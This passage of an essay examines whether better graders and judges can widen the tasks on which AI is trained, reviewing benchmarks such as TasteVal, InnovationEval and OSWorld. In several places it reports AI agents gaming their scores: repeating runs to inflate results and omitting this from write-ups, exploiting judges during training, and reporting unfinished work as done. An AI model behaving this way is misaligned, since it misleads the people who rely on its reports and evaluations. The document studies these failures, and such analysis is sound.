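The "seesaw effect" that Huang and colleagues saw fits this pattern. Goel and colleagues did find that skill transferred from medicine to machine learning, but both tasks were open-ended planning, with rubrics as the grader. Neither result gives much reason to expect training on mathematics alone to produce a good adviser.

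### The dispute over Anthropic's curves

In June 2026, transfer came up in a public disagreement about whether AI can take over AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers the possibility that progress will stall because more computing power and data can't produce good judgment. It calls this unlikely, arguing that every capability Anthropic can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, has "followed the same curve". The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the fuzzier skills are improving less and may level off at a lower point.

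No single chart in the essay compares the two kinds of skill, but the essay gives figures for several:

| Skill | Earlier result | Later result | How Anthropic scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | 3 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) | Timing, with correctness checks |
| Open-ended coding tasks | 26% succeed (November 2025) | 76% succeed (May 2026) | A Claude judge |
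| Choosing a better next step than a researcher did | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | A Claude judge that saw how the session ended |

The two percentages can be compared as odds. The odds of success on open-ended coding tasks rose by a factor of about 9 in six months, while the odds of choosing a better next step rose by a factor of 1.7 in five months. The comparison is crude, because the same gain in skill can move the odds by different amounts on different tests, but it seems to fit Ord's description better than Anthropic's.

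The tasks behind the steeper of these two curves may also be easier to grade than its name suggests. In Anthropic's example of an open-ended task, an upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, then confirmed a fix. Although the investigation was open-ended, it was easy to tell whether the jobs had stopped crashing.

The next-step test is closer to pure judgment. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour, and asked models what they would have done instead. These moments favour the model because the human choice was known to have gone badly. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. On an even mix of the two sets, the best model would beat the researcher roughly 42% of the time.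 Anthropic warns that the test is not a like-for-like comparison with humans, and says large gaps remain in choosing goals.

Past growth is also weak evidence about where a skill will level off. Many skills follow an S-curve:

```
s(t) = L / ( 1 + (L/s_0 − 1) · e^(−kt) )
```

s_0 is the starting score, L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate and t is time. Suppose two skills both start at 5% with the same k, but one has a ceiling of 95% and the other of 60%. When the first reaches 17%, the second is at 16%, and few tests could tell them apart. By the time the first reaches 89%, the second has almost stopped at 58%. Ord could therefore be right even if Anthropic's curves have matched so far.

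Broader measurements don't settle whether skill carries over. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also described those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

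### How well models choose experiments

The strongest evidence for Anthropic's side comes from TasteVal. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn designed it to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it writes code. The model describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent running on Opus 4.8 carries it out on a single AI chip and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

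The eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Code scores each result on a continuous scale. Twenty-four experts worked through the same coding agent with the same limits, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline. The main measure is:

```
compute multiplier = expert's chip time to reach a score / model's chip time to reach it
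```

The comparison uses the worse of the two final scores. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach that score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly across the eight tasks. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

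Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores relative to the expert's have improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period. The speed at which models reach a good result is therefore growing much faster than their ability to improve on it.

Models also have weaknesses. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. In a separate test, models had to predict an experiment's score before it ran. The best model had closed only half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend,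 models would close 90% of that gap around October 2030.

### Transfer, or a fuzzy skill made checkable?

Models do much better on TasteVal than on TASTE, possibly in part because TasteVal scores choices by their outcomes instead of by researchers' preferences. TasteVal also supplies the research problem, while on TASTE models have to judge which project is worth doing.

Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that leading developers may not yet be training directly for this skill. If so, the improvement would be transfer from other training. But outsiders don't know what these developers train on, and a task with quick feedback and a clear score is the kind a developer would choose.

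In one experiment, the researchers hid the scoring method, the validation data and all the scores on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores. The models still built their own test sets in almost every attempt, which suggests that some of their skill carries over to similar tasks with no visible score. If they had only learned to raise a visible score, hiding it should have left them with very little skill.

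Even if skill doesn't transfer to tasks without a grader, TasteVal supports the forecast that graders will keep widening the range of trainable tasks, because it lets a program score part of research judgment. But training on it would be expensive. Each attempt takes up to 40 hours of chip time, so five million attempts, the number used to train R1-Zero, could take 200 million hours and cost about $500 million at the study's price of $2.50 an hour.

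*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a way to reuse work that agents have already done. It looks through records of long tasks for points where the agent could have gone in two directions. Each branch then runs to completion, and the one with the better outcome becomes the right answer:

```
y = argmax over i in {1, 2} of U(E_i)
```

E_i is the evidence branch i produces, such as test results, and U turns that evidence into a number. The model being tested receives only the information available at the time and has to pick a branch. Once both branches have run, a program can grade any number of answers to the same question with almost no extra work.

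Trying both options and comparing the results works for a choice between two ways of writing a program, where the better design makes later changes easier. It won't work for a company deciding whether to enter Poland, because the company can't both enter and stay out. The method also can't reward an idea that neither option contains.

### Research that needs a new idea

AI models did much worse on InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether AI can make a discovery of its own, than on TasteVal. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better method of training models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The standard to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. SDPO was too recent for either model to have seen it, and the agents had no internet access.

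Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Fable's method didn't improve performance.

The agents had a measurable target, so a missing grader doesn't explain this failure. Both tried to exploit the target by repeating nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also failed to match its results, so carrying out a good idea was difficult too. Owen and Bye answer no, for now, to the question in their title, but InnovationEval has covered only one discovery so far, and they describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

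TasteVal requires less originality. A model classified 540 of the submissions from TasteVal's main experiment by how new their methods were and found no invented components. A search of about 1,600 experiments in the best attempts also found none. The human experts hadn't invented anything either: 72% of their submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing one and 8% modified one, so beating them on these tasks didn't take a new idea.

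*rTaste* (2026) reports something similar for small experiments that models proposed after reading a recent paper. Most were sound, but few opened a new direction. The experiments mainly tested that paper's claims or extended it in ways many researchers would have suggested.

Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton tested an agent on research with no numerical target. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, the agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing credit per question. The authors gave it two points out of six for a method of controlling a chatbot's personality and one out of six for a fault detector for neural networks.

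The agent handled the engineering well and ran hundreds of experiments. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when its method failed, and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little. It also left much of its time and computing credit unused. Some researchers think tighter controls on the agent would fix part of this. Although there were only two papers, and each grader had already chosen one way to answer the question, scores this low from people who know the problem well are better evidence about open-ended research than a judge's opinion would be.

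### Alignment research with and without a measure

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, includes both kinds of work. Some failures, such as deception and flattery, have public benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten of these failures while keeping the model's general abilities largely intact.

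The best methods reduced all ten. The improvements also held on a benchmark the agents hadn't worked on, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, designed methods for the same benchmarks and did worse, though they couldn't refine their methods through repeated tests, which gave the agents some advantage. Starting the agents off with human ideas made no difference.

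The gains on a new benchmark and larger models show that the agents' methods generalise, but not that their research skill transfers to problems without a benchmark. An earlier project in Anthropic's essay has the same limitation. Agents trying to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one recovered 97% of the performance lost by relying on the weak supervisor, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

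*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment also depends on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Even without trying to deceive anyone, agents working on these tasks could produce research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Progress on measurable failures might then make developers too confident about the failures they can't measure.

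### Is the missing grader the cause?

Models also fall short on ordinary professional work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the rubric points. A follow-up in November, summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

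The usual explanation for models' uneven strengths is that developers can train on what they can check. But work that is hard to check also tends to be longer, less clearly specified and more dependent on context, and any of these could hold models back. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched records of agents' work for properties that might explain the unevenness. It found little or no support for any of its hypotheses, but mostly attributes this to the limits of its data and method.

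*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that a task may look unverifiable today partly because of the limits of current models. If so, better models could make some of these tasks checkable without anyone designing a better rubric. For example, a judge that can reproduce a paper's experiments can check whether its results are real instead of guessing.

### Whether a better model is also a better judge

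Models have become better at doing research without reliably becoming good judges of it. They have improved steadily at rating arguments on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, but not at choosing between proposals on TASTE. The agent in the Princeton experiment could run hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, but it reviewed its own work too leniently.

InnovationEval shows that a judge would have to catch misleading omissions. The agents' write-ups weren't directly untrue, but they described the new methods in detail without saying that those methods did little or already existed. Fable 5 mentioned its repeated runs only in passing, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Owen and Bye report that the transcripts showed the agents knew the repeats would inflate their scores. A judge with access to the transcripts and the code might have found this too, but one that read only the write-ups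 would have had little reason to mark them down.

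## Limits that better graders would not remove

Training could fail even with a perfect grader, one that scored every answer as the best experts would and that no model could fool. The model might get too few attempts at the task or learn too little from each one, or the result of an attempt might not be known for months. To outsiders, a slowdown with one of these causes would look much like a failure of the graders, but it wouldn't support the stall forecast.

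### Attempts that nobody can repeat

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. This goes slightly further than Karpathy's condition that the model can start again. Coding qualifies because a thousand agents can each have a copy of the same repository, but shopping on Amazon doesn't because Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout.

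Patel's main example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Checking that an agent has ordered the right item is easy, yet models had improved much more slowly at computer use than at coding. Patel thinks the lack of repeatable practice is an underrated reason, alongside others such as a shortage of good images and video in the models' early training.

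The early figures support him. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that in March 2025, the computer-use tasks leading models could manage were about 50 times shorter than those they could manage in other fields, measured by how long the tasks take people. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reported that the best systems scored just over 40% on OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop tasks on which people score about 73%.

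Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 83.5% on a revised version of that benchmark, but it completed only 20.6% of the 108 longer tasks introduced in *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026). These tasks, such as filing an expense claim using several applications, take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Code awards nearly 90% of the points on OSWorld 2.0, so models were still bad at work that a program can mostly check.

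Scores have risen quickly since then. The table combines the June 2026 result with later ones from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. All the scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Model | Published | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 2.0, all tasks | 54.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 2.0, offline tasks | 72.6% |
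| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 2.1, offline tasks | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 2.1, offline tasks | 89.3% |

Some of the rise comes from changes to the test or its settings, since the same model gained about seven points between versions. Partial credit also hides a lot of unfinished work. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* leaderboard lists Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% without it, in a run for which Anthropic had modified some tasks and grading. Benchmarks also often score agents too low. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 failed attempts on five benchmarks and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong.

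AI agents have little room left to improve on simpler office work. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the best models scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, working only from screenshots. Patel's description of computer use as slow was fair in June but is now out of date.

His explanation may still be right, because he expected rapid progress once developers could train AI on copies of websites. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, these copies often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Chris Barber and JS Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. One researcher told them that many of the cheaper copies are too buggy to be useful.

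Better vision may also explain some of the progress. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate items on a screen, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%. Outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from practice on copies.

Nobody can copy a courtroom or a market so that a model can attempt the same task repeatedly. GRPO trains a model by comparing several attempts at one task, but a court hears a case once. The verdict shows whether the argument won, but not whether a different opening would have done better. A company that tries a second strategy a year later faces different customers and competitors, so comparing the results doesn't show how much of the difference came from the strategy.

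A grader that could predict the verdict from a legal argument would avoid this limit, since the developer could train on arguments without taking any to court. But experienced lawyers can't reliably make that prediction. A grader that only matched them would train a model to argue in the way lawyers think works, and any mistakes they share about what persuades a court would remain.

### One verdict at the end of a long attempt

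Toby Ord's argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) concerns how little a model can learn from each attempt. If the model passes a task with probability p, a pass-or-fail verdict carries at most this much information:

```
H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)   bits
```

A pass/fail verdict provides, on average, 1 bit of information if the model passes half the time and 0.14 bits if it passes 2% of the time. Ord estimates that an agent writes about a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour or two, so the verdict provides at most about a millionth of a bit per token. For pretraining, where the model predicts the next token of existing text, Ord estimates about 3 bits per token, so a million tokens could provide about three million bits.

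A rubric provides more information than a single verdict. OSWorld 2.0 has an average of 27 checkpoints per task. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of passing each one, the 27 verdicts would carry 27 bits. Adding them up with equal weights would leave only about 3.4 bits, because the total shows how many checkpoints the agent passed but not which ones. Scoring each dimension separately would preserve more, but even all 27 bits would be less than a hundred-thousandth of what pretraining offers for the same number of tokens. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from partial credit.

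Finer feedback also takes more work to produce. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided just over 300 computer tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals so that judges could assess an agent's progress during each task. The project used more than 67,000 human annotations.

Partial credit helps most on tasks that the model almost always fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A rubric can still give those failures different scores.

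Improving the judge adds much less information per token than shortening long attempts. Suppose the model passes half the time and the judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong at random. Each verdict then carries 0.53 bits, and a perfect judge would raise that to 1 bit, which is not quite double. Cutting an attempt from a million tokens to 100,000 would multiply the information per token by ten. This calculation covers only random errors, though, and a policy that exploits the judge's biases can do far more damage than the loss of half a bit per verdict.

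In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge points out that reinforcement learning works much better than such figures suggest, sometimes producing strong gains in as few as ten steps. His explanation is that the few bits reinforcement learning provides all concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any particular task. He notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, even though this imitation provides a signal on every token.

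Millidge calls his account speculative, and he sets aside errors in the reward. He also accepts that few bits are enough only when the model is already close to doing the task. If it isn't, the developer has to train it on examples of similar work first. Ord and Millidge both expect reinforcement learning to improve the skills it targets much more than other skills.

If they are right, a developer needs separate training for many kinds of work, however good the grader is. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Although the answers are easy to check in this case, Patel replies that training a model on how one laboratory prepares its slides wouldn't be worthwhile, and that most jobs consist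 of many such small tasks.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

Each step of reinforcement learning normally needs scores for what the current model has just written. If a business plan takes six months to succeed or fail, ten steps would take five years, and R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would take more than five thousand. Running more attempts at once makes each step more informative but doesn't shorten the wait.

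A developer could keep training the model while waiting for results, but those results would come from an older version of the model. Millidge observes that language models are unusually sensitive to this, and even moderately outdated attempts can make training stall or become unstable. Slow outcomes are probably more useful for testing judges than for training the model directly. A developer could compare a judge's scores for old business plans with how the businesses did, then use that judge to score new plans immediately.

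### What experts and strong judges cost

Recruiters offer civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. They advertise $170 an hour for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for this kind of work.

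If experts were paid $170 an hour and used the full 45 minutes for each of the 300 judgments, the blinded test by Goel and colleagues would cost about $38,000. A large developer could afford to repeat that test many times during training. Writing rubrics for RubricHub's 110,000 prompts would cost more, about $19 million at the same rate if each rubric took an expert an hour.

If experts replaced the judge throughout training, grading R1-Zero's five million answers in pairs, at 45 minutes a pair, would take nearly two million hours and cost roughly $320 million. Even with unlimited experts, a 45-minute wait at each of the 10,400 training steps would add up to 325 days.

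These sums are large for a university but small for a leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a training task at $200 to $2,000, and they worried more about quality than price. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. A researcher said it was difficult to make sure contractors weren't having a language model do the job.

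The cost of a strong judge depends mostly on how much it reads. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If it reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500, a verdict costs about 4.4 cents, and five million verdicts cost $220,000. Long tasks are much more expensive to grade. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task at 500,000 tokens each, for a total of $480 per training run. Having Fable 5.2 read all of those attempts once would add $256. Mechanize sells training tasks and has an interest in making cheap ones look wasteful, but the calculation shows that a judge can account for a large share of the total cost.

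The compute needed for a model's attempts at tasks may become a larger problem than grading them. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results that matching the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer takes about 10,000 times more training compute. He expects such increases to become impractical soon. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that the data behind this estimate is thin, that training has probably become more efficient, and that the price of any given level of capability falls quickly.

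Falling prices will make today's best judges cheap, but developers will use them to grade stronger models, which may need stronger judges. Developers can also save money by changing how the model does the task. When Artificial Analysis let models edit office files with code instead of through a browser, the cost of an attempt by Opus 5.5 fell from $2.90 to $0.94, and the top models scored slightly higher.

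### Learning from finished work

Patel's own answer to the shortage of practice is to let models learn from the work they do for users. He favours a method called on-policy self-distillation. A model that has spent a week on a project has the record of that week in its context, so it knows which approaches failed and how the organisation works. This version of the model becomes the teacher. The same model without the record becomes the student and attempts the same kind of work. Training then makes the student's word choices more like the teacher's. For each token the student writes, one simple version of the signal is:

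```
signal = log p(token | task, record of the session) − log p(token | task)
```

If the teacher assigns a token a higher probability than the student does, training makes the student more likely to write it. The student gets feedback on every token without an outside grader having to score the steps. The calculation resembles the self-internalization gap, but uses the record of the week instead of the rubric.

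But the teacher can only pass on what it concluded during the session. If it wrongly concluded that a customer left because of the price, the student learns that mistake too. In Patel's sketch of late 2027, a user therefore gives the week's work a thumbs up or down, and the model keeps lessons only from work the user approves. The user is also a grader, and may rely on the model's own account of what it did. In the Artificial Analysis tests, the model reported the work as done without mentioning any limits in 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points.

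Patel also describes a more speculative method, "dreaming", in which the model builds a simulation of the situation it has seen at work and practises there. EfficientZero, an earlier game-playing system, used simulated games this way and could probably beat a human novice after each had played a new Atari game for two hours. Simulating a company is much harder than simulating a video game, and a model could learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation just as it exploits mistakes by a judge.

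Scarce data is another obstacle. Patel's example of a model that already learns from use is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Those requests all teach it the same thing, which is whether programmers accept an edit. A single company's way of working yields far fewer examples. In his 2025 essay, Patel also expected diminishing returns, with the first thousand AI consultants learning a great deal from their jobs and the next thousand much less.

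## The two arguments and the questions that divide them

Even with perfect graders, slow outcomes and attempts that can't be repeated would limit training. The two forecasts differ on graders, and each rests on several claims that researchers can test separately. The forecasts share more of these claims than their conclusions suggest.

### The argument for widening

1. Models get better at judging as they get better in general.
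2. Judging an answer is easier than producing it, and rubrics, reference material and tools make it easier still.
3. Developers can fix a judge's errors once they find them.
4. Each better policy can be turned into a better judge for the next one.

If all of this is true, judges keep up with the models they grade, and developers can train on more and more kinds of work.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested much of this argument in *Rubric Curriculum RL* by training Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. The judge was a frozen copy of the same model, not a stronger one. The model being trained wrote eight stories per prompt, the judge compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, and each story's reward was its share of wins. Every 100 steps, the team added a criterion and gave it half of the total weight, splitting the rest among the older ones. Three professional annotators then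 each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the finished model and one from the original, in random order. They preferred the finished model's story 70.5% of the time. This is close to the test for a trainable task, but the results don't show whether the later steps still helped, because the annotators didn't compare versions from partway through training.

The same method worked better with larger models. In automated comparisons, the trained model's win rate over its own starting version rose from 54.6% with 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% with 14 billion. The steady rise in scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index also suggests that judging improves with general ability. But it does not improve everywhere, as the near-chance results on TASTE showed. Kinniment and colleagues describe November 2026 tests in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found more weaknesses of this kind.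 According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

There is good evidence that judging can be easier than doing. Motwani and colleagues had a model write several stories, compare them in pairs and pick the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2 preferred these picks to unselected stories more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

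Developers can also make checking easier by preparing aids such as answer keys and unit tests in advance, as Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. But for a question like "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players is enough to check only some of the answers. Wei also gives cases where checking is harder than doing the task, such as an essay, where verifying every statement can take longer than writing it. Many tasks are therefore easier to check than to do, and preparation adds to their number, but this isn't true of every task.

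*VeriFine* (2026) describes one way to fix a judge during training, for models that reason about physical tasks. The system checks for two warning signs: progress has stopped, or the judge's scores keep rising without better results on a fixed test. A separate judge scores that test with the help of human annotations. The system then collects uncertain, inconsistent or important cases from the newest policy's answers, gets human verdicts on some of them, and refines the judge on both good and bad examples. This can correct the judge for the ways the policy currently earns undeserved scores, but only if the people consulted recognise the faults.

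Motwani and colleagues changed the target on a schedule, adding criteria gradually, instead of waiting for errors to appear. In fiction, this mattered less than the pairwise comparisons. A model trained on comparisons with all the criteria present from the start won 69.6% of its matches against the original, and adding the criteria gradually raised this only to 73.9%. On HealthBench, the gradual approach produced most of the improvement, but the team had built its medical criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, which gives the method an advantage on that test.

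The claim that better policies make better judges has the least direct evidence. Motwani and colleagues never updated their judge, so their experiment doesn't test it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separately rates each stage of a similar loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research. The loop here can also be split into stages. A better policy has to make a better judge, the better judge has to give a more reliable reward, and that reward has to train a better policy. Experiments with judges of different sizes give some support to the later stages. The first stage looks sound for checking arguments but weak for choosing between research projects. If each stage passes on only part of the previous gain, the gains shrink toward zero with each round.

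### The argument for a stall

1. Training finds the judge's errors and rewards them.
2. Nobody can list every fault an answer might have.
3. The policy and the judge share blind spots.
4. Disagreement among experts limits what anyone can certify as good.
5. Stronger policies find subtler errors.

On this argument, policies eventually find errors faster than developers can remove them.

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that AI's abilities are growing fast while the capacity to check them is not. Taylor, who heads the company Axiomatic AI, is writing about safety testing rather than training, and he thinks public, standardised testing tools could close the gap. He shares the worry behind the stall forecast but does not predict a stall.

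Hardly anyone disputes that models learn to exploit the judges that score them in training. Motwani and colleagues, who are optimistic about judges, saw this in their own runs. When they trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the score on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell. This explains why a training run has to end or change its target, but it doesn't rule out that the next judge will be better.

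No rubric can list every fault, but the panel in the Scale AI experiment noticed faults that the rubric left out. Incomplete rubrics would therefore cause a lasting stall only if developers couldn't turn impressions like the panel's into a reliable reward.

Blind spots that the policy and the judge share are a more serious problem, because neither would detect them. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studied agents that rewrite a program and also write its tests. The agents could improve their test results without improving the program's performance on a hidden evaluation. One reason is that a test may contain the same mistaken assumption as the program. For example, if an agent writes both as though a delivery address never changes after an order, the program will ignore address changes and the tests will never include one.

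Still, the fiction judge was a copy of the policy, so it probably had nearly all the same blind spots, yet people preferred the trained model's stories. A model can therefore improve even when its judge shares its blind spots. Those blind spots limit how far it can improve, but a small model may be far from that limit.

The claim about expert disagreement is partly right. Motwani and colleagues cite work on creative writing in which expert annotators reached a kappa of about 0.6, which means moderate agreement after allowing for chance. A single verdict therefore doesn't settle which of two stories is better, but many uncertain verdicts can show that one model is better than another. Suppose the trained model's answer is better in 80% of pairs, and experts identify the better answer 70% of the time. They will then prefer the trained model in 62% of comparisons, and 1,000 independent comparisons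 would measure that to within about three points. Collecting more verdicts can't correct a mistake that most experts make.

The evidence that stronger policies find subtler errors is mixed. Proofs became harder to grade as DeepSeek's policy improved, larger policies peaked sooner in a creative writing experiment, and Fable 5 worked out hidden rubrics from relatively few scores. But policies of three sizes exploited the weak medical judge to nearly the same extent. The whole argument depends on stronger policies finding subtler errors, because the range of trainable tasks could still grow if each new judge withstood more training than the last, even if policies exploited every judge and every rubric was incomplete.

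### Checking the work of an adversary

An online debate about whether checking is easier than producing bears on both arguments. It began with computer programs. It is easy to write a program that obviously stops, but no general method can determine whether any given program will stop, so in this case producing an example is easier than checking one.

One reply was that a checker doesn't have to accept difficult cases. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches high and someone brings one barely over, you can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. A checker can likewise send back any program it can't follow.

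Critics answered that this works with a helpful producer but not with one trying to fool the checker. A hostile programmer can hide a flaw in one place, while the reviewer has to examine all the code. The defenders accepted that finding the flaw is hard, but argued that confirming it is usually easy once someone has pointed it out, so a second AI could search for flaws and report them. The critics replied that confirming one flaw after another never establishes that none are left. They also argued that people wouldn't notice the cases that fooled them, so knowing of few such cases is weak evidence that few exist.

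A policy in training can act as the adversary without intending to deceive, because GRPO makes whatever the judge overrates more common, which has much the same effect as a search for loopholes. The sand-pile reply does suggest that judges should give no credit for anything the answer doesn't support with evidence. For instance, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising the result as a product of two primes is very hard unless the producer also supplies the primes.

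This rule works well for proofs, citations and software, where a good answer can include its own evidence, but poorly for strategy. Nobody can prove, for example, that a company should enter the Polish market, so a judge that required proof would reject bold and timid plans alike, or reward only the parts of a plan that are easy to document. Both sides are therefore right about some tasks.

### A race between the judge and the policy

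Motwani and colleagues give a formula for what a judge contributes. Suppose the policy writes two answers and the judge picks one. The expected gain in quality over picking at random is:

```
gain = μ · ν
```

μ is the average difference in quality between the two answers. ν is how much more often than half the time the judge picks the better one, with larger differences counting for more. If answers differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 70% of the time regardless of the size of the difference, the gain is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The team proves that, in an idealised version of reinforcement learning, a small enough training step improves quality in proportion to this gain.

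The gain can disappear in three ways. The policy's answers may become equally good or bad, leaving nothing to choose between. The judge may become unable to tell better answers from worse ones. Or the judge may come to prefer the worse ones, which makes the gain negative and further training harmful. Better judging would not fix the first problem, but the stall forecast predicts the other two.

Whether they happen depends on two rates, which a simple model can show:

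```
e_n = e_0 · (1 − c)^n
S_n = S_0 · g^n
expected errors found = e_n · S_n
```

e_n is the chance that the judge in generation n overrates a new type of answer, and c is the share of that error which each generation removes. S_n is the number of new types of answer that the policy tries during training, and g is the factor by which this search grows each generation. The expected number of errors found falls if g · (1 − c) is less than 1 and rises if it is more.

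All the numbers in the table are invented. The judge's error halves each generation, while the search grows by 50% in one setting and triples in the other.

| Generation | Judge's error | Types tried, slow growth | Chance of finding an error | Types tried, fast growth | Chance of finding an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 63% | 100 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 150 | 53% | 300 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 225 | 43% | 900 | 89% |
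| 3 | 0.125% | 338 | 34% | 2,700 | 97% |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 506 | 27% | 8,100 | 99% |

If growth is slow, training gets safer and developers can move on to harder tasks, but if it is fast, models soon find something to exploit in almost every run. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers would show the same excellent progress in both cases, because the judge is the same.

A shared blind spot changes the result even when the search grows slowly. Suppose 0.1% of answer types fool every generation of judge, and the rest of the error halves with each generation. The chance that the search finds an error falls from 63% to 51% by generation 3, but climbs to 93% by generation 8. A few generations of improvement are therefore weak evidence that the improvement will last.

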